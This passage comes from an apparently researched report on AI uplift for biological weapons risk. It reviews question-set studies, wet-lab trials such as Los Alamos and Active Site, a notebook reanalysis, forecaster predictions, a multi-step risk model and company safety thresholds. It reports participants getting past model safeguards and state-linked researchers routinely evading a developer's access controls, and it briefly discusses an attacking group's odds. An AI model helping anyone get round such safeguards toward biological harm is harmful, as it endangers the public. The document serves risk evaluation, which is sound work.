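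These comparisons slightly favor the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had at most 30. The results on the question sets also came from very few people. The study used 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and collected about two answers to each, all from the same ten novices, so one unusually careful or careless person could noticeably change the result.

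#### Worse than the model alone

On most of the tests, the best model did better by itself than the novices did with models to help them.

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge in many fields | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) |

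On the first of these, a novice who had copied the best model's answer would have scored almost twice as well. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions, used a weaker model, or rejected good advice in favour of bad. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense in a test where the model is usually the better judge, but it would also lead a novice to accept the wrong firing temperature.

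The results on Humanity's Last Exam appear to show the opposite, because people and models did better together than the best model did alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. It is also possible that some novices found the answers. A few came across questions from this exam and from LAB-Bench posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early as a result. The study included only 18 of the exam's questions, with one participant each, so this is weak evidence that novices add something of their own.

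#### What the help consisted of

When asked which kind of help had been most useful, 35% of the study's assisted participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose detecting errors. Yet an analysis of what they wrote showed that models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points and made no clear difference to how often participants explained or researched things for themselves. Zhang and colleagues therefore think error correction may account for more of the improvement than the participants realised.

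That would fit the argument about relational knowledge, since people may value an explanation they asked for and forget a mistake the model caught in passing. But a language model sorted the written responses into these categories, and the 95% confidence interval for error correction ran from 6 to 67 points, so this is a tentative finding to follow up in a larger study.

One result suggests that the benefit comes from finding sources instead. On the longest task, a virology design exercise, the researchers gave every participant the key published paper at the start. Novices without models scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed most of the benefit because participants no longer had to search for it. If so, much of the benefit novices got from models elsewhere was help finding the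 right text. Only about 15 people did the task, though, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit of some other kind.

The participants were poor judges of their own answers. Those who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Models improved the match between confidence and accuracy. When using models, 83% of participants tried to check what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers.

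Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They inferred this from participants' written notes, so anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The percentage also seems to count some people more than once, since it fits a total of 77 and the study had only 57 people. The researchers may have counted each person once for every test taken. The safeguards evidently did not prevent the overall gain, but the 89.6% is a doubtful measure of how often they failed.

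### Plans written on paper

Earlier studies asked people to write plans instead of answering questions. The best known is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation. Participants with different levels of expertise planned a hypothetical attack, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. Judges found no statistically significant difference between the groups' plans. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and those written with the other scored slightly higher.

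The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to answer. In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI avoided this problem by using a research version of GPT-4. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or both the internet and the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

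These results were reasonable findings about the models of 2023, though the samples could have missed a modest effect. They are very weak evidence about current models, but people still cite them to argue that chatbots add nothing to a search engine. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans that scored 0.64 on average with models and 0.37 with the internet alone. The reviewers did not consider even the best plan fully workable. Because the participants were experts, the gain is weak evidence of what a novice would achieve.

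Planning studies come closer than question sets to testing whether someone can organise a long piece of work. But the score is a judge's opinion of a document, and the Livermore weapons that failed in 1953 must also have looked credible on paper. Outsiders often can't check the judging. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, complain that Anthropic did not publish the scoring scheme for an earlier trial of this kind, so readers could not tell what its scores meant. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed scheme could itself be a guide, but Ho and Berg point out that developers also leave out harmless details such as the range of possible scores.

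### What a computer test omits

Every question in the Virology Capabilities Test describes, in suitable terms, a problem that somebody has already noticed, and lists the correct explanation among wrong ones. A novice at a bench has no such list, and has to notice the problem and describe it well before a model can help. A novice potter, for example, may not see a hairline crack until the bowl leaks, and may then blame the glaze. High scores on the test show that models can give good advice when asked good questions, but not how often novices would ask them.

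Ho and Berg therefore regard the evidence as lopsided. A model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be able to help an amateur. They still think the Virology Capabilities Test is more informative than LAB-Bench. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find mistakes that its designers added to published procedures, but a real user could look up the correct version.

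Written tests also leave out somatic tacit knowledge, the manual skill that people learn through practice, as well as access to a laboratory and its equipment. Ho and Berg doubt that leaving out manual skill is as damaging as some sceptics believe. Virologists who discuss these risks do not treat it as much more important than the other obstacles, and plenty of tacit knowledge is not somatic. The scores are evidence against the view that unwritten knowledge of every kind would defeat a novice, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a lack of manual skill alone would.

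The organisations that run the tests are fairly open about these limits. Reflection AI states that the virology scores do not measure laboratory work or how much a model improves its user's results. Scale Labs, the research group at Scale AI, notes that its participants handled no biological materials and that anyone using such knowledge would still have to apply it in the real world. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, but that its limited judgement and perspective still made human input necessary. Novices have much less judgement to contribute than experts do.

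Ho and Berg conclude that settling the argument about manual skill would probably require trials in a physical laboratory. They add that researchers could still overestimate the help by choosing too easy a task or by providing equipment that a real group would struggle to obtain. They might also underestimate it, because participants have less time and less reason to persist than a determined group would.

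## Trials of AI help in physical laboratories

Researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory ran one of the first trials of AI help in which beginners did the physical work themselves (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). They recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological or chemical materials. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an older OpenAI model, and five to use the internet alone.

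Everyone attempted the same common three-day exercise in genetic engineering with bacteria. Each day's work depended on the previous day's, so one mistake could end the attempt. Those who failed could try once more.

| | With the model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the first day's work | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished the second day's work | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Finished the third day's work | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
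| Succeeded on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Succeeded within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The paper gives the last figure for the internet-only group as three of five, but it reports only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second.

Ten people are too few to show that the model caused the difference between three successes and one. If the model made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still have put three or four of them in the group with the model about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their results are consistent with uplift, and that measuring it would take more participants.

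Experts also helped people in both groups who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word a question to the model. This help probably raised both groups' success rates above what novices working alone would achieve. It may also have narrowed the gap between the groups, if people without a model needed help more often.

The pilot's observations of how people used the model are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, though a beginner can at least see that error. The o1 model did not seem to make this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

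Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies of this kind should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail what each person does. Such records are valuable, but in a large enough randomised trial, differences in aptitude and motivation largely even out between the groups.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe earlier hands-on studies of AI help as rare and either very small, short or both. They cite the Los Alamos pilot, work by Anthropic, and the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. If that description is fair, AISI's work with novices was too small or too short to estimate precisely how much models help over weeks of laboratory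 work.

### The Active Site trial

A much larger trial had finished before the Los Alamos paper appeared. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to a post on the website of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The post's author helped to run the trial.

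Hong and colleagues accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. Although they were novices in the laboratory, many therefore had a background that would help them understand what they read.

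The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of general training in using models. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks (156 hours in total) and could not study the tasks at home.

Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no technical instruction. The organisers told them only what each task should achieve. They had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment, and choose supplies from a list that included things they did not need. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that, unlike the Los Alamos participants, they could not ask an expert.

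The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core of the trial because they resemble stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the organisers kept the tasks unconnected and used low-risk materials.

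The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The trial used them without the classifiers that companies add to block dangerous requests. Participants could switch between models freely. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

### Who completed the tasks

The researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, as did five of the 76 without them.

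| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

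Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture comes closest to significance. By the paper's estimate, half of the people with models had succeeded at it after about 31 days, compared with about 45 days for those without. Those who succeeded with models typically needed three attempts, compared with four for those who succeeded without them.

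The cell culture result looks stronger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, of whom 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a difference that does reach statistical significance. Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the numbers left out were nearly equal, at 13 with models and 12 without. A bigger concern is that Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. A benefit in cell culture is likely, but the trial doesn't prove it.

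In the internet-only group, 55% also succeeded at cell culture, without a teacher or a model. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be much harder, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and how to tell by eye whether they are healthy. Many novices evidently learned enough of this from videos, text and repeated attempts. This is good evidence that an unwritten skill can be ordinary enough to pick up in a few weeks, as SecureBio argued in its ranking of skills. The high success rate also limits how much a model could add, since even if everyone with a model succeeded, the risk ratio would be only about 1.8.

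### Why a doubling remains possible

The success rates of 5.2% with models and 6.6% without them do not prove that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded that one or two more could change the result. If two more people with models had finished, their group's success rate would have been 7.8% and the risk ratio 1.18 instead of 0.79.

If models really doubled the success rate, from 6% to 12%, a trial of this size would produce, on average, about five successes without models and nine with them. But in about 12% of such trials, the group with models would by chance have no more successes than the other group, which is unusual but not rare enough to dismiss.

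Given the internet-only success rate of 6.6%, the limits of the confidence interval correspond to success rates of about 1.6% and 17% with models. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. It gives reasonable evidence against a fivefold increase, which would have produced about 25 successes instead of the four observed.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. At the actual rate of 6.6% without models, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting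 a doubling of the 6.6% rate.

An easier task would produce more successes, but it might not show whether a model helps. The Los Alamos researchers had this problem because their volunteers could mostly finish without a model once an expert had helped them. Counting partial progress on a hard task partly avoids the problem.

### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks other than pipetting into steps, such as starting, requesting supplies and obtaining a first usable result. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models reached that step. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.

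This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 22 steps are not independent tests. Anyone who finishes a task has passed all its earlier steps, so if a few more people in one group start a task, that group's figures can rise at several steps. The earliest steps also show only that someone began a task or requested supplies, which may not lead to further progress. In molecular cloning, people with models requested supplies sooner, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates.

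A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps still favoured the group with AI models. The estimated probability that AI models helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task. Each task also had an intermediate milestone, chosen in advance. More people with AI models reached it in three of the four tasks, and the two groups were almost equal in the fourth, virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

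The researchers also combined all five tasks to estimate the risk ratio for success at one typical task of this kind. The estimate was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and they calculated an 85.5% probability that the true ratio was above 1. The interval for the main result has the same upper limit, but only by coincidence, because the main result concerns people who finished all three core tasks.

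To combine the tasks, the statistical model assumes that the effects of help on different tasks are related. It moves each task's result towards the average, especially when there were few successes. It also allows for some people being better than others at all the tasks. Under these assumptions, the estimate for the three core tasks rose from 0.79 to 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

That rise came from the assumptions and from results elsewhere in the trial, where the group with models had mostly done slightly better, not from anyone finishing more tasks. The assumptions are sensible if models help with laboratory work in general, but less convincing if models help people look after cells and give them bad advice about DNA, which is roughly what the participants' conversations with the models suggest. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had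 succeeded. The figure of 1.4 is a reasonable summary of a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than an effect of that size in the measure they had chosen beforehand.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

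| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts lay between those of the other two groups. Each group had so few forecasters that the differences between groups could be due to chance, though their order stayed the same in most of Parry and colleagues' checks.

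The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, even without AI. People often suspect experts of the opposite error, exaggerating how hard their work is. The virologists may have forgotten what it is like not to know the basics, or imagined beginners who had somebody to ask.

Dividing the median forecast with AI by the median forecast without it suggests that virologists expected models to raise the success rate by about a third and superforecasters expected models to double it. This is a rough calculation, since the median of the individual forecasters' ratios could be different. But the virologists' error about how often beginners would succeed was far larger than any error about how much AI would help them.

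### How people used the models

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People with models rated it above any single model, even though they used models more often than any one website. This fits the earlier point that video can show a movement or the appearance of healthy cells better than text. But the comparison slightly disadvantages AI, because participants who found it very helpful might have split their answers among models from three companies, while YouTube was a single option.

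Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the tasks did not simply feel harder to the people with models. They had probably found faults in the advice that the other group never saw.

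The participants sent an average of 23 messages a day. In the available records, 40% never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failed experiment might have got them better advice. In METR's post, the trial's co-organiser argues that such a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. If participants are slow to learn how to use a model, its abilities will look smaller than they are.

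People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did not clearly do better at cell culture. But people who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit from using the models. Researchers could test whether better use matters by randomly assigning some people to receive much more training in using the models.

### Wrong plans and failed laboratory work

Models had beaten virologists on written questions but did not clearly help novices at the bench. Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the models' advice. They report that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong supplies for molecular cloning, and that novices might not recognise a wrong answer. The novices' lack of manual skill may also have contributed.

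Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later tried to separate the two explanations for the cloning task by reading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez and colleagues published the results in November 2026. Before starting laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this part entirely at a computer, with no manual skill, and a good adviser could have given them the answer in a sentence or two.

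According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI models requested supplies, and 56 of those requests included the correct components. Only 12 people completed the task, so it looked as though 44 of the 56 had failed during the lab work.

But many people had requested several components and later used the wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt. Of these people, 27 had used the wrong components and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked.

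| Of the 60 who requested supplies | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Had the wrong plan | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

The number of successes stayed the same in the reanalysis, but the apparent reason for most of the failures changed. In the original analysis, 44 of the 48 failures (92%) happened after people had a workable plan. In the reanalysis, only 17 (35%) did. Most failures now appeared to come from mistakes in the plan, which is explicit knowledge, rather than from mistakes in carrying it out.

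SecureBio had a position to defend, because Jia and colleagues had argued nine days earlier that inexperience is a weak safeguard, and Nelly Mak was an author of both articles. But the recoding is more than an opinion, because it is based on notebooks that participants kept during the trial. The materials someone used in an experiment are also better evidence of their plan than a list of everything they ordered.

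#### How far to trust the 41%

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate with a workable plan could be "as high as 41%". They acknowledge that people with wrong plans might have failed in the laboratory even with a workable one. The 29 people with workable plans were not a random sample, because they had managed to get or recognise the right advice. Some of the qualities that helped them do that, such as patience and care, would also have helped them in the laboratory.

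The trial provides some evidence that the same people tended to succeed at different tasks. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who completed virus production and cloning had completed all three core tasks. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have completed all three, but four did in one group and five in the other. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some people were better at laboratory work in general. Participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture.

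So better plans might have helped the other 31 people less than the 41% suggests. The following calculation shows how much this matters, assuming that all 60 had a workable plan, that the 29 did as well as before, and that nothing changed in the internet-only group.

| Assumed success rate of the other 31 | Total successes with models | Share of all 77 | Risk ratio against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
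| None succeed | 12 | 16% | 0.85 |
| Half the rate of the 29 (21%) | About 18 | 24% | 1.3 |
| Same rate as the 29 (41%) | About 25 | 32% | 1.75 |

Correcting the plans might therefore have made no difference, or it might have turned a slight disadvantage into a clear benefit. Even the most favourable case is less than a doubling for this task. A better model could exceed that case by also helping at the bench, or by getting some of the 17 people who never requested supplies to start.

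Using only the last attempt may also have exaggerated the number of wrong plans. Someone could have started with the right components, made a mistake in the laboratory, blamed the components, and switched to the wrong ones. The reanalysis would count that failure as a bad plan, even though poor laboratory work caused the switch. People who succeeded had no reason to change their plans. A fuller analysis would follow every attempt, especially the first change of plan after a failure.

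The 56, 29 and 12 all refer to people with models. In the internet-only group, 14 people completed the cloning task, but the success rate among those with workable plans can't be compared with the 41% unless somebody has recoded the group's notebooks in the same way. If 34 people in that group had workable plans, the rate would also be 41%, and both groups would have been equally capable at the bench. If only 20 did, the rate would be 70%, and the people with models would look much worse at the practical work.

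Without that comparison, the reanalysis also can't show that the models did harm. The groups requested correct supplies at similar rates, although only by the generous measure that the reanalysis replaced. The models' bad advice may have been no worse than what people found on their own. If so, it would explain why the models didn't help, but not why the group without them did slightly better, a difference that chance is enough to explain.

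Practical difficulties could also account for many of the failures in the reanalysis. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 17 still failed. Some may have lacked manual skill, while others may have run out of time or followed bad advice about a later step. The reanalysis covers only one of the five tasks, so it can't explain why few people succeeded at producing the virus or measuring RNA.

The trial's most important result for the debate about tacit knowledge is that the models seem to have helped most with cell culture, which people had expected to depend on skills learned from a mentor, and least with cloning, where much of the problem could be solved on a computer. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but had trouble getting correct answers about DNA. Beginners can get better at a procedure by repeating it, but practice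 will not make the wrong components work. This suggests that researchers should not assume that models can help with text-based tasks but not manual ones.

### Trials with newer models

Later models can give correct advice about a DNA design even if the people using them are no more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes the reanalysis found, and answer badly worded questions much better. If so, the trial probably underestimates how much current models would help with planning molecular cloning. There is less evidence about the rest of the work, because the reanalysis did not test the newer models with new novices in a laboratory.

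No such trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same day as the reanalysis, describes a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting experimental data. It is meant to measure how well AI agents read ambiguous images and results, which matters for diagnosing failed experiments. But the agents do not handle the samples, and no novice has to act on their conclusions.

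Timing partly explains the gap. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR post therefore proposes separate trials about every six months to check whether the quicker computer tests are still a good guide. It argues that finding people who can organise such trials is harder than finding the money. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial.

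After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis suggested how many people had worked from the wrong plan. If they are right about 2026, a trial of the same size would probably again produce about five successes with models and fail to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

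## From help with single steps to an estimate of risk

Most trials of AI help measure success at separate tasks, but a group that wanted to do serious harm would have to complete a series of them. Small benefits at several steps could combine into a large one, or a single step that the group cannot manage could make the other steps useless. The simplest way to compare these possibilities is to multiply the chances of success at each step and then allow for how many people try.

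### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a project has five steps, that a group has to complete all of them, and that success at one does not affect success at another. If the chances at the steps are p₁ to p₅, the chance of finishing the project is:

- P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

With a 60% chance at each step, P is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, so a group that will probably manage any given step will still usually fail overall. If an adviser raises the chance at two of the steps to 90%, P becomes 0.6³ × 0.9², or 17.5%. Each improvement multiplies P by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so together they multiply it by 2.25.

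Now suppose that one of the steps the adviser can't help with has only a 5% chance of success. The same help still multiplies the overall chance of success by 2.25, but that raises it only from 0.65% to 1.5%.

| Five-step project | Help given | Success without help | Success with help | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps at 60% | Two steps raised to 90% | 7.8% | 17.5% | 2.25 |
| One step at 5%, four at 60% | Two of the four raised to 90% | 0.65% | 1.5% | 2.25 |
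| One step at 5%, four at 60% | The 5% step raised to 50% | 0.65% | 6.5% | 10 |
| All steps at 60% | All five raised to 72% | 7.8% | 19.3% | 2.5 |

The first two rows have the same risk ratio, but the gain is nearly 10 percentage points in one and less than 1 in the other. A study of the steps that models help with can estimate the ratio, but it can't show how likely the whole project is to succeed.

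Researchers could easily miss a benefit like the one in the last row. A trial the size of Active Site's is too small to reliably detect an improvement from 60% to 72% at one step, yet the same improvement at each of five steps multiplies the overall chance of success by 2.5. The effects of bad advice also multiply. If the adviser in the first row misled the group at a third step and cut its chance there from 60% to 30%, the overall ratio would fall from 2.25 to about 1.1.

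### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Real groups can try again after a failure. If each attempt at a step has an independent chance p of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Ten attempts raise a 5% chance to 40%. With two attempts at every step, the first project in the table would have a 42% chance of success without an adviser, up from 7.8%, and a 58% chance with one. The adviser would then multiply the chance of success by only 1.4, because retrying would already overcome many of the failures that the adviser helps prevent.

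Retrying helps a lot if a 5% success rate means that any group succeeds about once in twenty attempts, but not if it means that one group in twenty can do the step and the other nineteen never will. The number of people who had succeeded by the end of a trial isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Groups also need to notice that they have failed, which was a problem for Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, who exaggerated their own progress.

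Success at one step is often linked to success at another. People who succeeded at one task in the Active Site trial, for example, seemed somewhat more likely to succeed at others. Multiplying the average success rates ignores this link and can give far too low an estimate. If half of all groups have a 90% chance at each of five steps and the other half have a 30% chance, the average at each step is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 7.8%. But 59% of the more capable groups would finish, and almost none of the others, so about 30% of all groups would succeed.

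Links between steps can also make the estimate too high, because an unnoticed early mistake may spoil later work that the group could otherwise have done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's tests, reports that the model tended to miss how errors compound over a long programme. Multiplying the chances of success at each step is still correct if each chance takes into account how the group did the earlier steps. Few studies can supply such figures, because researchers usually let participants start each task afresh.

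Teams can assign each step to whoever is best at it. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of success at each of three steps and 30% at each of the other two, and a partner has the opposite strengths. Working alone, they would finish 6.6% and 2.2% of the time, but by dividing the steps they would finish 59% of the time. Cooperation is an extra step that can also fail. If the pair has only a 50% chance of staying together and keeping the project hidden, their chance of finishing falls to 30%.

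A group may also buy the result of a step or find a route that doesn't need it. If it can avoid the step with a 5% chance of success, its overall chance rises from 0.65% to 13%, far more than it gains from the adviser's help with two easier steps. An analyst who lists what a good laboratory would do may therefore include steps that a less demanding group would skip, and an analyst without practical experience may leave out steps that everyone needs.

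Because it needs so many corrections, the product is a poor forecast of any real group's chances, and is more useful for testing an argument. Anyone who claims that a model greatly increases the danger should be able to explain which steps it helps with and why the remaining steps would not still stop most groups.

### How many people try

A chance of success applies to one group that makes the attempt. To estimate risk, one also needs the number of groups and the harm that a success would do:

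- expected successes = number of groups that try × chance of success for each
- expected harm = expected successes × average harm from a success

Probably few groups try. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the publication that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit focused on long-term risks, said the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it.

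This record is good evidence that few trained people want to carry out such an attack. It doesn't show what would happen if many more people had the skills, because people who complete a doctorate may have different motives from those who don't. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. He fears that there may be many such people, and that one will eventually act if killing on a large scale becomes easy.

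The number of groups that try may also depend on what people believe about AI. If publicity about AI convinced three times as many groups to make an attempt, the expected number of successes would triple even if the models gave no useful help. Publicity could also reduce harm, if people who would otherwise have used explosives wasted their time on something beyond their ability. Estimates of uplift usually hold the number of attempts fixed, because no trial can measure it.

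### Novices and trained people

Novices have the most to learn, but trained people are nearer to success. The following invented example gives both groups useful help.

| Group | Chances at the five steps | Help given | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | One at 5%, four at 60% | Two of the 60% steps raised to 90% | 0.65% to 1.5% |
| Trained people | One at 30%, four at 90% | The 30% step raised to 60% | 20% to 39% |

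The risk ratio is slightly higher for novices (2.25) than for trained people (2). But the help raises the success rate by 0.8 percentage points for novices and by nearly 20 for trained people, so about 24 novices would have to make an attempt for every trained person before it produced as many extra successes among novices. Laboratory trials can't show whether that many novices would try, because that depends on people's motives and on the size of each group.

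Those who worry most about novices point out that people without specialist training vastly outnumber those with it, and that people with the skill for an attack rarely want to carry one out. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over a hundred national security specialists, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled groups and states. The survey shows what worries experts, but it is not separate evidence that novices would succeed.

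The case for concentrating on trained people is that they are closer to success and can also use a model better. In the chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. The model gave figures in the same confident tone whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. Users could tell which only by working the figures out again, which usually takes a specialist. Trained people are also likely to benefit sooner, so a company that waits for evidence of success among novices may learn of the risk late.

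People with scientific training who lack one particular speciality may gain the most. Anthropic tested this with a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a strategy to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Each pair used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than every pair with one. Judges estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

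The result is striking, but six pairs are very few. Even if speciality made no difference, pairs without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five. Every pair worked with the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The judges also assessed only written plans. The result does suggest that a model can substitute for a missing specialist, as Sandbrink expected, at least in planning and among people who already know how to do research.

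Bettelheim and Owens also describe real misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Between December and August, the company disrupted five cases in which people might have been using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that research efforts linked to hostile states routinely got round its access controls, not as evidence of an imminent threat. The researchers in those two cases were not novices. However, the company can count only the misuse it notices, and it struggled to tell whether a researcher's purpose was harmful.

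Trials have mostly recruited novices, partly because they are easier to compare: they start with roughly the same experience, whereas two experts may differ by fifteen years of practice. Researchers could account for this by having each expert do similar tasks with and without a model, in random order, and comparing each person's results. Nobody appears to have published a trial like this in a physical laboratory, so the claim that trained people gain more is based on written exercises and experts' ratings. The best evidence about novices comes from laboratory work with models from 2025.

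### How OpenAI and Anthropic use the evidence

AI companies have to decide what to release before the evidence is settled. OpenAI and Anthropic have set thresholds in advance for how much a model may help with dangerous biological or chemical work before they add stronger safeguards.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | "High": could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm | Act as if the model crosses it |
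| June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | CB-1: could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons | Act as if the model crosses it |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | CB-2: could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons | Not crossed, though a close judgement |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | Act as if the model crosses it |
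| September 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | CB-2 | Not crossed |

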